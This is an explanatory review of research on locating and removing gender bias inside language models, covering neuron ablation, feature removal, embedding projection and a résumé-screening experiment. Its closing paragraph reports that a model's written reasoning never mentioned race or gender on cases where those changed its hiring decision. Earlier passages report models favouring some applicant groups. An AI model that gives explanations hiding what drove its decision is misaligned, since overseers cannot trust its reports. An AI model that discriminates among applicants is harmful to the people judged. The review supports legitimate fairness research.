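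This fits the claim that an unmodified model shows less bias near the embedding output than in later layers, but the method itself tends to produce that pattern. At the embedding output, the vector at the last word contains nothing about the words before it, so it can't reveal a stereotype about an occupation mentioned earlier in the sentence, even if that occupation's own embedding is strongly gendered. Predictions from early layers also often just complete a common phrase. For example, some layers of LLaMA-2 predicted "light" or "long" after "day".

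Prakash and Lee also debiased the three models by training them on sentence pairs such as "women like shopping" and "men like shopping". They adjusted only the query and value matrices in the attention blocks and left the embedding table unchanged. The debiased models followed similar curves, usually at a slightly lower level. At the output, the StereoSet gender score, where 50 is neutral, fell from 69.3 to 62.2 in LLaMA, from 68.1 to 64.1 in LLaMA-2 and from 69.3 to 68.2 in OPT. So changing the attention blocks alone can reduce bias, at least modestly.

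The improvement wasn't consistent, though. OPT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs worsened from 64.2 to 67.3. Sometimes one stereotype replaced another. For example, LLaMA-2 described a janitor as "icky" before debiasing and as "uneducated" afterward.

### Why studies of newer models disagree

Two 2026 studies of the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 found the relevant neurons at opposite ends of the network. Both studied units inside the feed-forward blocks, not entries of the residual stream.

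*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (May 2026) describes a search for neurons that respond more strongly to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. In the larger of its two datasets, each sentence contains a gendered term or a neutral equivalent, along with a matching pronoun. Most of the neurons found were in the first one to three layers of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

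In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for neurons that push a model towards a stereotyped answer. They gave models prompts such as "___ are always too sensitive about things" and measured the gap between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men" in the blank. To score each neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and added up how strongly the gap responded. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 31 and 32, the last two in Llama 3.1.

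Both results can be right. The first method favours early layers because a neuron there can respond directly to "she" in the input, while the second favours late layers because a neuron there affects the score for "Women" almost directly. The methods also measure different things: the first measures gender information given in the text, and the second measures stereotypes, including ones about religion, age and five other attributes. Even with the same gendered sentences, two older selection methods found more neurons in later layers, though switching off those neurons gave less precise control over gendered wording.

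The result can also depend on where in a feed-forward block researchers take the measurement. In Llama models, each neuron computes two numbers and multiplies them before the block writes to the residual stream. In *Fairness Pruning* (July 2026), Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López compared activations for prompts that differ in one word, such as "A man approached the officer on the street" and the same sentence about a woman. They tested two Llama 3.2 models and Salamandra-2B, a model with much more Spanish in its training data. Differences in the two separate numbers were spread over many layers, often with a peak in the middle layers, but the average difference in their product was largest in the last layer in all 30 combinations of model, language and type of bias.

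Gender had the weakest signal of the five types of bias and was the least concentrated. The 50 neurons with the highest gender scores came from 12 layers in the smaller Llama model and 18 in the larger one. The score is an average absolute difference that isn't adjusted for the normal size of a layer's activations. If activations are larger in the last layer, neurons there will score higher even if gender doesn't affect them proportionally more.

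In April 2026, D'Souza ranked neurons in GPT-2 Small by dividing each neuron's activation for a stereotyped word by its activation for an anti-stereotyped or unrelated word. The 200 highest ratios were spread across all twelve layers, with peaks in layers 0 and 5 for attention and layer 4 for the feed-forward blocks. But one ratio was over 700,000, which is about what you get from dividing 0.7 by 0.000001, so the ranking may favour neurons that were almost inactive for the comparison word. The test also covered race, religion and professions, and only 255 of its 2,106 sentences were about gender.

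Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied connections between components instead of neurons. They estimated how much the probability of male words after "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" would change if one connection carried information from the same sentence with "doctor" replaced by "broadcaster", the occupation their models treated most neutrally. The important connections for gender and nationality bias were mainly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 Large, and layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama-2. The Llama-2 connections span 14 of its 32 layers, although the paper describes the bias as highly localised. Replacing "doctor" with "broadcaster" changes more than the gender association, so some of these connections may just carry the meaning of "doctor".

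The important connections also changed when Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences. A map of bias in one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

### Switching components off

If the components that a study identifies really carry the bias, switching them off should reduce it. Gamboa and colleagues report the largest reduction. They used BBQ, a test in which a short text mentions two people from different groups and a question asks which of them fits a stereotype. When the text doesn't reveal the answer, the right choice is "unknown". If a is the share of right answers and b is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype, the bias score is

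s = (1 − a)(2b − 1)

For example, a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 give 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The table shows the scores before and after they set the selected neurons to zero, along with accuracy on tests of general knowledge:

| Model | Bias score | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

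Llama's bias score fell by 85%, but its accuracy on general knowledge also fell by about ten points. A model that guesses at random follows the stereotype in half of its wrong answers, which gives it a bias score of zero. Some of Llama's improvement could therefore come from its answers becoming less reliable in general. Gemma and Olmo improved less but also lost less accuracy. The scores average over seven types of bias, so they don't show how much gender bias fell.

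When Chandna and colleagues corrupted the most important connections, gender bias fell by 20% to 22% in GPT-2 Small and 25% to 29% in Llama-2, but only by 1% to 3% in GPT-2 Large. Performance on a grammar test fell in all three models, by up to 10% in GPT-2 Large. Their bias score measures only the probability of male words, so it would also fall if a model replaced "him" with "the" without becoming more neutral about the gender of doctors.

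Switching off single neurons in GPT-2 Small had almost no effect. D'Souza set the 100 entries of the embedding output with the highest ratios to zero, one at a time. No single change made the stereotyped word more than 0.71% less likely, and about half made it more likely. Among the changes to attention heads and feed-forward blocks, 42% and 41% respectively increased the stereotype. The embedding test is weak evidence about projection, because a gender direction is usually spread over many of the 768 entries and each test removed only one.

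Bias also grew in some of the experiments by Martra and colleagues. They switched off between 1 and 40 neurons by setting them to zero, and found that the effect on bias could change direction as they switched off more. This happens because their score measures how strongly a neuron responds to a change of group, but not which way it pushes the prediction. Suppose two neurons both respond strongly, but one adds 0.5 to the preference for a stereotyped answer and the other subtracts 0.3, for a net preference of 0.2. Switching off the first reverses the bias to −0.3, while switching off the second increases it to 0.5.

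Martra and colleagues switched off gender neurons only in Salamandra-2B, so most of their evidence comes from religion, age and race. General abilities hardly changed, and the smaller Llama model kept 99.5% of its performance on average. The researchers contrast their results with an earlier study of BERT that selected neurons by the direction of their influence. In that study, switching off one to three neurons per stereotype consistently lowered BERT's confidence in stereotyped answers.

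### Reducing bias without losing gender

A model can also look less biased because it no longer recognises gender at all. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested for this in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They had it assign a gender to names, where there is usually a right answer, and to 41 professions, where any consistent preference is a stereotype. Before any changes, it labelled 87% of the names correctly.

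They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In each layer, they selected 100 features in two ways, by how much the features affected the predicted word and by how closely their activity followed a demographic group. They then set these features to zero.

Removing the features that affected the prediction reduced gender stereotypes about professions without reducing accuracy on names, so the model doesn't appear to use exactly the same features for stereotypes and for recognising gender. But the same approach increased bias when the model predicted how much education a profession requires. For that task, removing the features that correlated with the groups worked better.

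The gains may also be small in practice. In one of their examples, profession bias fell by 6% while accuracy on names rose by 0.75%. They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and an even split,

KL = p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

where p is the share of "male" answers. If a model gives 90% male answers, KL is 0.368. A reduction of 6% brings it to 0.346, which corresponds to about 89% male answers. The formula can also miss stereotypes if it combines all professions. A model that called every nurse female and every mechanic male could have an even split overall and score zero.

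### Why a location doesn't show where to edit

A component can have a strong effect even if most of the stereotype is stored elsewhere. In the earlier example, "nurse" starts with a gender component of −0.3, and a feed-forward block that responds to nursing adds −0.8, for a total of −1.1. Suppose "man" has a gender component of 1 and doesn't activate that block.

If we replace the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man", the final gender component rises from −1.1 to 1. Mediation analysis attributes the whole change of 2.1 to the embedding. But 0.8 of it comes from the later block, which no longer receives the signal it responds to. Projecting gender out of the embedding would not remove that part.

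Mediation analysis could test embedding debiasing more directly, though none of these studies used it this way. Instead of inserting values from "man", researchers could insert the projected embedding of "nurse" and measure how much y changes. If y rose from 0.14 to nearly 1, GPT-2's preference for "she" would depend mostly on the gender component of the embedding. If y hardly changed, the later layers would be producing the preference from other information about nurses.

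A strong effect in the last layers doesn't show that debiasing the embedding will fail. Suppose a neuron in layer 31 reads the gender component of its input and raises the score of "she" when that component is negative. Switching off the neuron would reduce the bias, so a search would correctly identify it. But if the gender component comes entirely from the embedding, projecting it out there would work just as well, because the neuron would then read zero.

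Two components may also carry the same association. If the model prefers "she" whenever it receives a female signal from either the embedding or a later block, removing only one of these signals doesn't change that preference. Switching off one component at a time would then make it look as if neither matters, when in fact both do.

D'Souza proposes a similar explanation for why removing neurons had so little effect in GPT-2 Small: the remaining neurons still carry the stereotype, and later attention heads can bring it back from the embeddings. Editing only the embeddings or only the later layers can therefore fail, because the stereotype remains in the other.

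## Whether lower internal bias makes a model's decisions fairer

Lower internal bias doesn't reliably make a model's decisions fairer. Orgad and colleagues made RoBERTa's decisions fairer while leaving most of the gender information in its vectors, and much of the bias returned when they retrained the classifier on top. Other researchers lowered an internal bias score and saw little change in the decisions. Most of this evidence comes from older models fine-tuned for each task. In newer models that work from a prompt alone, editing the internal vectors looks more promising. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated bias in hiring decisions this way in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), but they edited every layer and didn't test the embedding layer alone.

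### Fair decisions from gendered vectors

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios. They debiased only the training data, in three ways:

- Scrubbing removed first names and gendered words.
- Subsampling dropped biographies until each occupation had as many women as men.
- Oversampling repeated biographies of the rarer gender until the numbers were equal.

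They trained ten models on each version and used compression to measure how easily a probe could extract gender. They also measured the gap between women and men in how often the model recognised their real occupation. Finally, they froze each fine-tuned RoBERTa and trained a new classifier on top of it, using the original, unbalanced data.

The table gives the average size of the gap over the 28 occupations, calculated from the totals in the paper. The last column gives the correlation between the gap and the share of women in each occupation. This correlation is high if the model does better on women in mostly female occupations and on men in mostly male ones. Arrows show the change after retraining the classifier.

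| Training data | Compression | Average gap (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 8.5 → 8.9 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 7.7 → 9.3 | 0.73 → 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 5.7 → 7.7 | 0.32 → 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 7.2 → 7.1 | 0.70 → 0.71 |

Subsampling made the decisions much fairer without reducing accuracy, but it didn't significantly change compression. Retraining the classifier then reversed more than half of the improvement in the gap and most of that in the correlation. Scrubbing lowered compression the most. It improved fairness less than subsampling did, but the improvement remained after retraining. Oversampling made gender much easier to extract, and after retraining those models were more biased than the original.

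A model can make fair decisions even when its vectors encode gender. Suppose the last layer gives each biography a vector (m, g), where m is how surgical the text sounds and g is the person's gender, −1 for a woman and 1 for a man. The classifier predicts "surgeon" if m + wg is positive and "nurse" otherwise. If balanced training data leads to w = 0, a man and a woman with m = 0.2 both get "surgeon". If unbalanced data leads to w = 0.5, the man scores 0.7 and the woman −0.3, so only the man gets "surgeon". A probe would detect gender equally well in both cases, because the vectors are the same.

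Orgad and colleagues confirmed this with a RoBERTa model that they didn't fine-tune. They trained only the classifier on top, once with the original data and once with the subsampled data. With the original data, the average gap was 11.0 points and the correlation was 0.84. With the subsampled data, the gap was 5.8 points and the correlation was 0.16. The layers were identical in both cases, so every layer-wise score would be too. This fits Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's suggestion that much of a fine-tuned model's bias may be in the classifier.

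### Which internal score tracked the decisions

The second task, tested with WinoBias, was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues hid the pronouns and trained the probe to predict an occupation's stereotypical gender from the occupation word's vector, then tested it on occupations it hadn't seen. This probe comes closer to measuring gender bias than the biography probe, which mostly measures stated gender.

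Adding gender-swapped copies of the training text lowered compression, the measure of internal bias, from 1.98 to 1.50. The gap in F1, a measure of accuracy, between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that go against it fell from 6.6 points to 2.3. After retraining, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the original model. In this case, the model's decisions became fairer as its internal bias fell, and most of the improvement in fairness remained after retraining.

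Across all the models for this task, compression explained 82% of the variance in the F1 difference before retraining and 71% afterwards. CEAT, which applies an association test like SEAT to words in Reddit comments, explained 25% before and 0.5% afterwards. In the occupation task, compression explained 5% of the variance in the total gap before retraining and 45% afterwards. CEAT explained at most 8% of the variance in any measure of bias in that task.

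Compression was therefore the better score, but the 82% is weak evidence for it because the models fall into two groups. Those with gender-swapped training text had a compression of about 1.5 and a small F1 difference, and those without it had a compression of about 2 and a large F1 difference. Any score that separated the two groups would correlate strongly with the F1 difference.

The correlation also depends on which dataset is used to measure compression. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that it disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers measured compression on WinoBias instead of the task's own dataset.

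### Disagreement in older models

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, looked for the same link in static embeddings. They raised or lowered the bias in word2vec and fastText embeddings, froze them, and trained systems on top to resolve pronouns in English and detect hate speech in English and Spanish. They then compared each system's performance gap between groups with its embeddings' score on WEAT, the test for static embeddings that SEAT is based on. The two measures correlated moderately for pronoun resolution with word2vec, but not with fastText, and no pattern held across the tasks.

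Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, which projects gender out of word embeddings. They expected it to lower WEAT, a measure of bias in the embeddings, without making decisions fairer, because it hardly changes which words are neighbours. That seems too pessimistic, at least for natural language inference. When Dev and colleagues projected gender out of GloVe embeddings, their model became noticeably more likely to answer "neutral" when judging whether a sentence about someone in an occupation implies the same sentence about a man or a woman.

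Some of the disagreement came from the choice of words used to compute WEAT. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that when those words were taken from the decision tests, WEAT scores had a moderate to high correlation with bias in pronoun resolution, but still little or no correlation with bias in hate-speech detection. Even an embedding table with a WEAT score of zero left an F1 difference of about 0.1 in pronoun resolution.

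*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 transformers, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For gender, CEAT's correlations with four measures of toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.12 to 0.21. StereoSet's correlation with stereotypes in generated text was −0.32, which wasn't statistically significant.

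Matching the internal bias measure to the behavior being tested strengthened the correlation between them in one case. CEAT normally compares pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues used toxic and non-toxic words instead, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. Its correlations with bias in two toxicity classifiers were still only 0.04 and 0.17.

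Extrinsic scores can also be unstable. A more random sampling setting raised the share of GPT-2's sentences with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) documents that intrinsic scores often disagree with one another, depending on the sentence templates and vectors that researchers choose.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Anyone who debiases an embedding table before fine-tuning the model needs to know whether the improvement survives. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it on scrubbed biographies. In one experiment they added random noise to every number in the embedding table. In another they used SentDebias, which projects a gender subspace out of a model's word vectors.

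Both changes reduced the intrinsic score, which compares how strongly RoBERTa associates "she" and "he" with each occupation. But the gaps in the fine-tuned model's decisions hardly changed. At every strength of SentDebias, the model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons if their original biographies used "he".

The fine-tuning data mattered more than the intrinsic score. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A change in the intrinsic score as large as SentDebias achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

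Neither experiment isolates the effect of debiasing the embeddings. The noise damaged far more than gender information. With one kind of noise, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 78.6%, below the 80.4% of a RoBERTa without pretraining. Fine-tuning then had to rebuild much of the model, including its stereotypes, from the biographies.

*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that SentDebias leaves the model's internal representations unchanged and, on this kind of intrinsic score, debiases the pronouns instead of the occupations. The score can therefore fall even if the layers are as biased as before.

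Tokpo and colleagues tested three debiasing methods on the larger BERT and on ALBERT. In BERT, Kaneko and Bollegala's method sharply lowered the SEAT score but worsened a score based on word probabilities, and SentDebias did the opposite. None of the three methods, used alone, consistently made the fine-tuned models' decisions fairer.

Some evidence suggests that reducing internal bias can make a model's decisions fairer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that fine-tuning a model with a debiasing objective could still reduce bias after the classifier was replaced and the model was fine-tuned on another task without that objective. Dev and colleagues also found a benefit after fine-tuning, even when they edited RoBERTa's embedding table only once. Debiasing the vectors helped less in Steed and colleagues' experiments, possibly because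 the biographies they used contain many more clues to gender than Dev and colleagues' short test sentences.

Balancing the training data made little difference in Steed and colleagues' study but a large one in Orgad and colleagues' study. The reason is unclear, but Steed and colleagues used scrubbed biographies, which contain fewer explicit references to gender that could bias the model's decisions. They also relied partly on a correlation of 0.94 between the occupation gaps with and without balancing, which would stay high even if balancing had halved every gap.

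### Models that work from a prompt

A model that is only prompted gets no task-specific training that could overwrite its earlier associations. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested how closely bias before prompting matches bias after it in four models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families.

The bias scores come from WinoBias sentences with 40 occupations. An occupation's score is the difference between how often the model chose it as the person "he" refers to and how often it chose it as the person "she" refers to. One set of scores comes from the model's next-word probabilities and the other from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The two sets had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

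A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the amount of bias can still change. The table gives the average absolute score in percentage points:

| Model | Next-word probabilities | Prompt | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

In the larger Llama model, a prompt more than halved the bias, although the correlation was still 0.94. In the smaller one, the prompt lowered the score from 27.7 to 7.3 for sentences with only one possible reading, but raised it from 46.0 to 48.7 for sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person.

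Training a model to follow instructions didn't change the pattern much. In Mistral 7B, the average score from next-word probabilities fell from 40.9 to 34.1 after this training, and the correlation between the two versions was 0.99.

These results make the fine-tuning studies a poor guide to prompted models. An association from pretraining is more likely to affect the answer if nothing retrains the weights. But Sivakumar and colleagues calculated their "intrinsic" bias scores from next-word probabilities, which depend on the whole network, rather than from the vectors in any layer. They claim only a correlation, and using the same sentences and formula for both scores makes agreement more likely. So the study doesn't show that a layer-wise score would predict a prompted model's answers, or that debiasing the embedding would change them.

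Prompts designed to reduce bias were unreliable. The best existing method lowered the smaller Llama model's score from 27.8 to 5.7 and the correlation to 0.69. With the same method, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon.

### Editing every layer in a hiring task

Much of the evidence on fine-tuned models comes from Bias in Bios. A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this dataset is too simple to test methods that edit a model's internal features. Karvonen and Marks used a more realistic task, deciding whether to interview a job applicant. They changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from IT workers to signal race and gender.

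Karvonen and Marks told the models not to discriminate in every prompt. With a simple prompt, the race and gender gaps in interview rates were small. When they added details from a company's careers page, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. A stereotype score showing that a model associates IT jobs with men would have suggested a gap in favour of men.

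They then edited four open models while the models ran. From a separate set of artificial examples, they estimated a race direction and a gender direction at each layer. For a direction u of length one, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average components along u. If the average is 5 for men and 3 for women, every vector gets a component of 4. Ordinary projection would set it to 0, far from the values the later layers normally receive. In early tests, projection badly damaged the two Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every word position.

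The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. In Mistral Small, for example, realistic details had raised the racial gap from 2 points to 11, and the edit brought it close to zero. The gender results, which the paper gives mainly as plots, follow the same pattern with generally smaller gaps. The edit also reduced racial bias when a college affiliation was the only clue to the applicant's race.

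The cost varied between models:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Applicants accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to bias correction. This explanation is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if its race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have added only about 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general.

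Karvonen and Marks's result is strong evidence that changing internal vectors can make decisions fairer without fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about embedding debiasing, because they didn't compare the full edit with an edit to the embedding or to any other single layer. They also studied a different kind of bias, in which the gender revealed by a résumé unfairly affected the model's decision. The edit keeps that gender from affecting the decision, but they point out that an edited model may still associate nurses with women.

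*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) proposes masking neurons temporarily, depending on the conversation, because a model can't adapt to a new context after neurons are permanently removed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still lists as a basic difficulty for the field that an intrinsic score sometimes changes when behaviour doesn't.

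### Choosing an intervention

Suppose a company wants to reduce gender bias in a hiring model and is choosing between editing the embedding table and editing every layer. Layer-wise scores can show whether each edit removed the gender information it was meant to remove. Any that remains in the later layers is a useful warning if the company plans to retrain part of the model, as the subsampled RoBERTa models showed. The company should compute the scores on its own résumés, since compression on one dataset may be unrelated to decisions on another.

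But the company can't tell from the scores which applicants the model favours, by how much, or whether an edit has made the model accept many more people. To find out, it would have to run the same résumés with different names and pronouns through the original model and both edited versions, and compare the interview rates. It would need to test with the full prompt it plans to use in practice, because most of the bias didn't appear with the simple prompts in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

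Reading the model's explanations cannot replace this test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.
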